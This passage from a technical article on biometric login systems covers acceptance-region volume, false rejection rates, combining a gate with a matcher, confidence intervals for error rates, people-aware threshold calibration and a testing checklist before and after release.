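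The same contrast appears in the real data. In the face data of Zhao and colleagues, the box around a user's samples filled 5.8 × 10⁻⁹⁸ of the cube on average. Making every side 10 per cent longer, to leave room for new samples, multiplies the volume by 1.1⁵¹², or about 10²¹, but the average is still below 10⁻⁷⁶ of the cube. For the 27 touch features, the average box filled about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ of the cube, and the same margin raises that to about 1 in 600. The standard deviation of the touch volumes was four times their average, so some boxes must have been far larger.

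### Where the real cost comes from

Real systems refuse more genuine users than this because the designer doesn't know p(x) and has to estimate it. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, distinguish two errors. Excess volume arises when the model can't represent any region close to the ideal one, as with a linear SVM, whose boundary is flat. Missing mass arises when the learned region holds fewer of the user's future samples than the designer intended, mainly because there were too few training samples.

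Their basic rule starts from K candidate regions, fixed in advance. It keeps those that hold at least a share α − φ of the n training samples and picks the smallest, with a tolerance of

φ = √((ln K + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen region contains at least a fraction α − 2φ of the user's future samples and is no larger than the smallest candidate region that actually contains a fraction α of them.

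With 1,000 candidates, a δ of 0.05 and 310 samples, about as many as each user had for training in the face data, the region could miss its target by 26 percentage points. Guaranteeing a miss of no more than one point under the same conditions would take about 212,000 samples. These are worst-case figures, and most users would fare better, but they show why a share set on the training samples does not guarantee the FRR.

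The third cause is change after enrolment, which even a perfect estimate of p(x) would not prevent. In the example with 512 features and a standard deviation of 0.1, suppose every feature drifts by 0.03, less than a third of its normal variation. A region that held 99 per cent of the user's samples at enrolment would then reject about 18 per cent of them. A region that held all but one in a million would reject only about 1 in 2,000, and its AR would still be about 10⁻¹⁶⁷. A designer with many features can therefore set a loose outer boundary and rely on the matcher inside it to tell people apart, but 27 varied features are too few for this.

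### A complete design

Consider a matcher with an FRR of 3 per cent, an AR of 0.04 and a threshold at its EER, so that its FPR is also 3 per cent. The operator adds a gate that refuses 1 per cent of genuine samples and passes 1 per cent of random vectors. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *t-EER*, give the formulas for two checks that an input must both pass. If the checks fail independently,

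FRR = 0.03 + 0.01 − 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0397

FPR = 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0297

p = 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004

where p is now the chance that a random vector gets through both. The gate adds just under one genuine refusal per hundred attempts and makes a random vector a hundred times less likely to succeed. Over five attempts, the attacker's chance falls from 18.5 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

The assumption of independence needs checking. Kinnunen and colleagues consider it reasonable for a voice matcher and a detector of fake speech, because the two test for different things. It is harder to justify for a gate and a matcher that use the same feature vector. The random vectors that pass a distance-based gate are those closest to genuine data, and the matcher may be more likely to accept them too.

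| Share of random vectors past the gate that the matcher accepts | p | 5 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 0.0004 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 0.002 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 0.005 | 2.5% | 22% |
| 100% | 0.01 | 4.9% | 39% |

Dependence can thus make p 25 times as high. It hardly changes the FRR, which is 3 per cent if the matcher would have refused every sample the gate refuses and 4 per cent if the two never refuse the same sample.

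For genuine users, it matters more whether failures cluster. If each attempt failed independently 3.97 per cent of the time, five failures in a row would occur about once in ten million logins, but a user whose camera the gate always rejects would fail all five attempts at every login.

The tester can measure p directly by sending random vectors through the gate and the matcher together. A million vectors should produce about 400 acceptances if the layers are independent and up to 10,000 if they are not.

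### Choosing what to tighten

An operator who wants to keep the attacker's chance of success below 1 per cent over 50 attempts needs a p of about 0.0002, half of what the independent design achieves. The operator could retrain the matcher to halve its AR, tighten the gate so that it passes only 0.5 per cent of random vectors, or allow 25 attempts instead of 50. The lower cap affects genuine users least, because hardly any of them fail 25 times in a row, whereas a tighter gate immediately rejects more genuine samples.

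If p is 0.01, a single attempt reaches the 1 per cent limit, so no cap on attempts would be enough. The operator would need a matcher with a smaller acceptance region or a gate that uses different information, such as the raw image.

The calculation also shows when to stop tightening the gate. In the independent design, an ordinary impostor who can present their own face five times has a 14 per cent chance of success, 70 times that of the random-input attacker. A tighter gate would not lower the impostor's chance. The next improvement should be a more accurate matcher or a stricter threshold. The operator can read from the matcher's error curve how often a stricter threshold would refuse genuine users.

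### Reporting the result

An EER is of little use in judging such a design, because few operators set the threshold where the two error rates are equal. Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, compared seven ready-made matchers and found that the usual summary figures can lead to the wrong choice. For faces, FaceNet had a lower EER than ArcFace, 3.9 per cent against 4.4 per cent. But at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, FaceNet rejected 8.6 per cent of genuine pairs and ArcFace 7.8 per cent. Two voice matchers scored 0.975 and 1.000 for the area under the ROC curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, but at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 one rejected 55 per cent of genuine pairs and the other 5 per cent.

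They recommend reporting the false rejection rate at the false match rate the system will actually use, with a confidence interval and the number of comparisons, as the ISO/IEC standard already specifies. The number of comparisons also limits the claims a test can support. Their fingerprint set had 14,400 impostor pairs, so a claim about a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would be based on only one or two expected errors.

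Their checklist does not cover random inputs, so the tester has to add the AR, and also the RAR if the interface takes raw inputs. A complete headline result might read: "At an FPR of 0.1 per cent, and with no user's AR above 0.0002, the whole system refused 4 per cent of genuine attempts by 50 people (95 per cent interval 2.3 to 6.9)." The 4 per cent should include genuine attempts refused by the gate.

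The interval in this example is wide because its sample size is the number of people, not the number of attempts. If each of the 50 people made 200 attempts, treating all 10,000 attempts as independent would give an interval of 3.6 to 4.4 per cent. But if individual FRRs have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the standard error is 8/√50, or 1.1 points, and the 10,000 attempts carry only as much information as 300 independent ones. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) recommends Wilson intervals, a standard method that works for rates near zero, adjusted for this kind of dependence. In the paper's simulations, several common alternatives, including some that resample the data, gave intervals that were too narrow. Ahmed and Imtiaz resampled pairs rather than people, and acknowledge that their own intervals may be too narrow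 for this reason.

A test that includes only a few people from a group can miss a high failure rate in that group. If ten people with a certain skin tone are tested and none has trouble logging in, up to 26 per cent of people with that skin tone could still have trouble, at 95 per cent confidence. Reporting "no failures" for the group without saying how many people were tested would be misleading.

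### False-accept guarantees that count people

The same dependence affects the threshold. Operators often set it by comparing everyone in a calibration set with everyone else. With 1,000 people this gives 499,500 pairs, but each person appears in 999 of them, so one person who resembles many others raises hundreds of scores. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, tested thresholds set this way. One method, which treated the pairs as independent, should have exceeded its false-accept limit in at most 5 per cent of calibration sets but did so in up to 55 per cent.

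Khazem's own method, COVE, ranks each attempt instead of using a fixed threshold:

1. Take one sample from each of m calibration people, and add the new input and the claimed user's stored sample.
2. Compute the similarity of all N = (m + 2)(m + 1)/2 pairs.
3. Accept if the new input and the stored sample are among the αN most similar pairs.

If an impostor and the claimed user come from the same population as the calibration people, their pair is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. The chance of a false acceptance is therefore at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores. With 1,000 calibration people plus these two, there are 501,501 pairs, so at an α of 1 in 10,000 a pair must rank in the top 50 to be accepted. Khazem tested two fixed-threshold rules with the same guarantee, and neither can accept anyone at that α. The better one needs an α of at least 1 in 501.

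The guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. In a typical test, the false-accept rate exceeded its limit for about 46 per cent of the sets. When the calibration items came from different product categories than the test items, the rate reached 2.48 times its limit. Khazem tested the method on objects, birds, cars, clothes and landmarks, but not on faces.

The guarantee covers ordinary impostors, not random vectors. A weaker limit in the same paper applies to each input separately and caps its chance of acceptance, averaged over users, at αN/(m + 1). The proof does not require the input to be a genuine image, so this limit should extend to random vectors. With 1,000 people and an α of 1 in 10,000, the limit is 5 per cent, which is too high to spare an operator from measuring the AR.

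### One score for the matcher and the detector

Researchers who compare many designs often want a single number. Kinnunen and colleagues argue that separate scores for a matcher and an attack detector can mislead, because the detector that scores best alone does not always protect the matcher best. Their tandem equal error rate, or t-EER, measures the performance of the two together. With two thresholds to adjust, there are many settings at which the rate of refusing genuine users equals the overall rate of false acceptances, and these settings depend on what share of the test's impostors are attacks. At one setting, the system refuses genuine users, accepts ordinary impostors and accepts attacks at the same rate. This rate is the concurrent t-EER, which does not depend on the share of attacks.

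The t-EER is better for comparing designs than for setting thresholds. In the worked design the three rates are 3.97, 2.97 and 0.04 per cent. To make them equal, the operator would have to loosen the gate until about 3 per cent of random vectors got through, which would give an attacker a 14 per cent chance of getting one through in five attempts. The t-EER formulas also assume that the gate and matcher are independent, so a tester should count joint outcomes instead if the two share features.

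An alternative is to weight each kind of error. *Investigating the Potential of Multi-Stage Score Fusion in Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (2025) and *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026) both report a measure that does this, the a-DCF, alongside equal error rates. The a-DCF combines the three rates according to how serious and how common each error is, much as w does in the optimal rule. The weights are a judgement, but readers can see them and disagree.

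### Before release

1. Write down the highest acceptable FRR and FPR, and the highest acceptable chance of success for an attacker who uses every permitted attempt.
2. Send random vectors through the finished system for every user and record the number accepted. Include distributions that played no part in training.
3. If the interface takes raw inputs, repeat the test with several kinds of random image or trace.
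4. Measure the FRR of the whole system on samples from other days and devices.
5. List the FRR and AR of the worst-served users, and the FRR of each group with the number of people in it.
6. Count the people who fail five times in a row, and check that they can log in another way.
7. Check that the attempt counter works on every interface and includes inputs that the gate refuses.
8. Try to submit a feature vector from an unregistered device.
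9. Keep the test data and settings, and repeat the tests whenever the feature extractor, the gate or a user's model changes.

### Signs of failure after launch

The logs of a live system don't record who was at the sensor, so the operator can't compute the FRR directly. A refusal followed within seconds by the correct PIN on the same phone was probably a genuine user, and the rate of such refusals is a reasonable substitute. A slow rise in this rate across most users suggests that people have changed since enrolment and should enrol again. A sudden rise on one phone model points to a camera or software update. If the rate falls while logins by PIN increase, the people refused most often may have stopped trying the biometric login, and the system may not have improved.

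If gate refusals rise on many accounts without a matching rise in correct PINs afterwards, they probably don't come from genuine users. Accepted inputs are also worth checking, especially those with a gate score close to the cutoff or a matcher score far above the user's previous scores. A linear SVM can score random vectors above real samples, so an unusually good match may be the only visible sign that an attack on it has succeeded.
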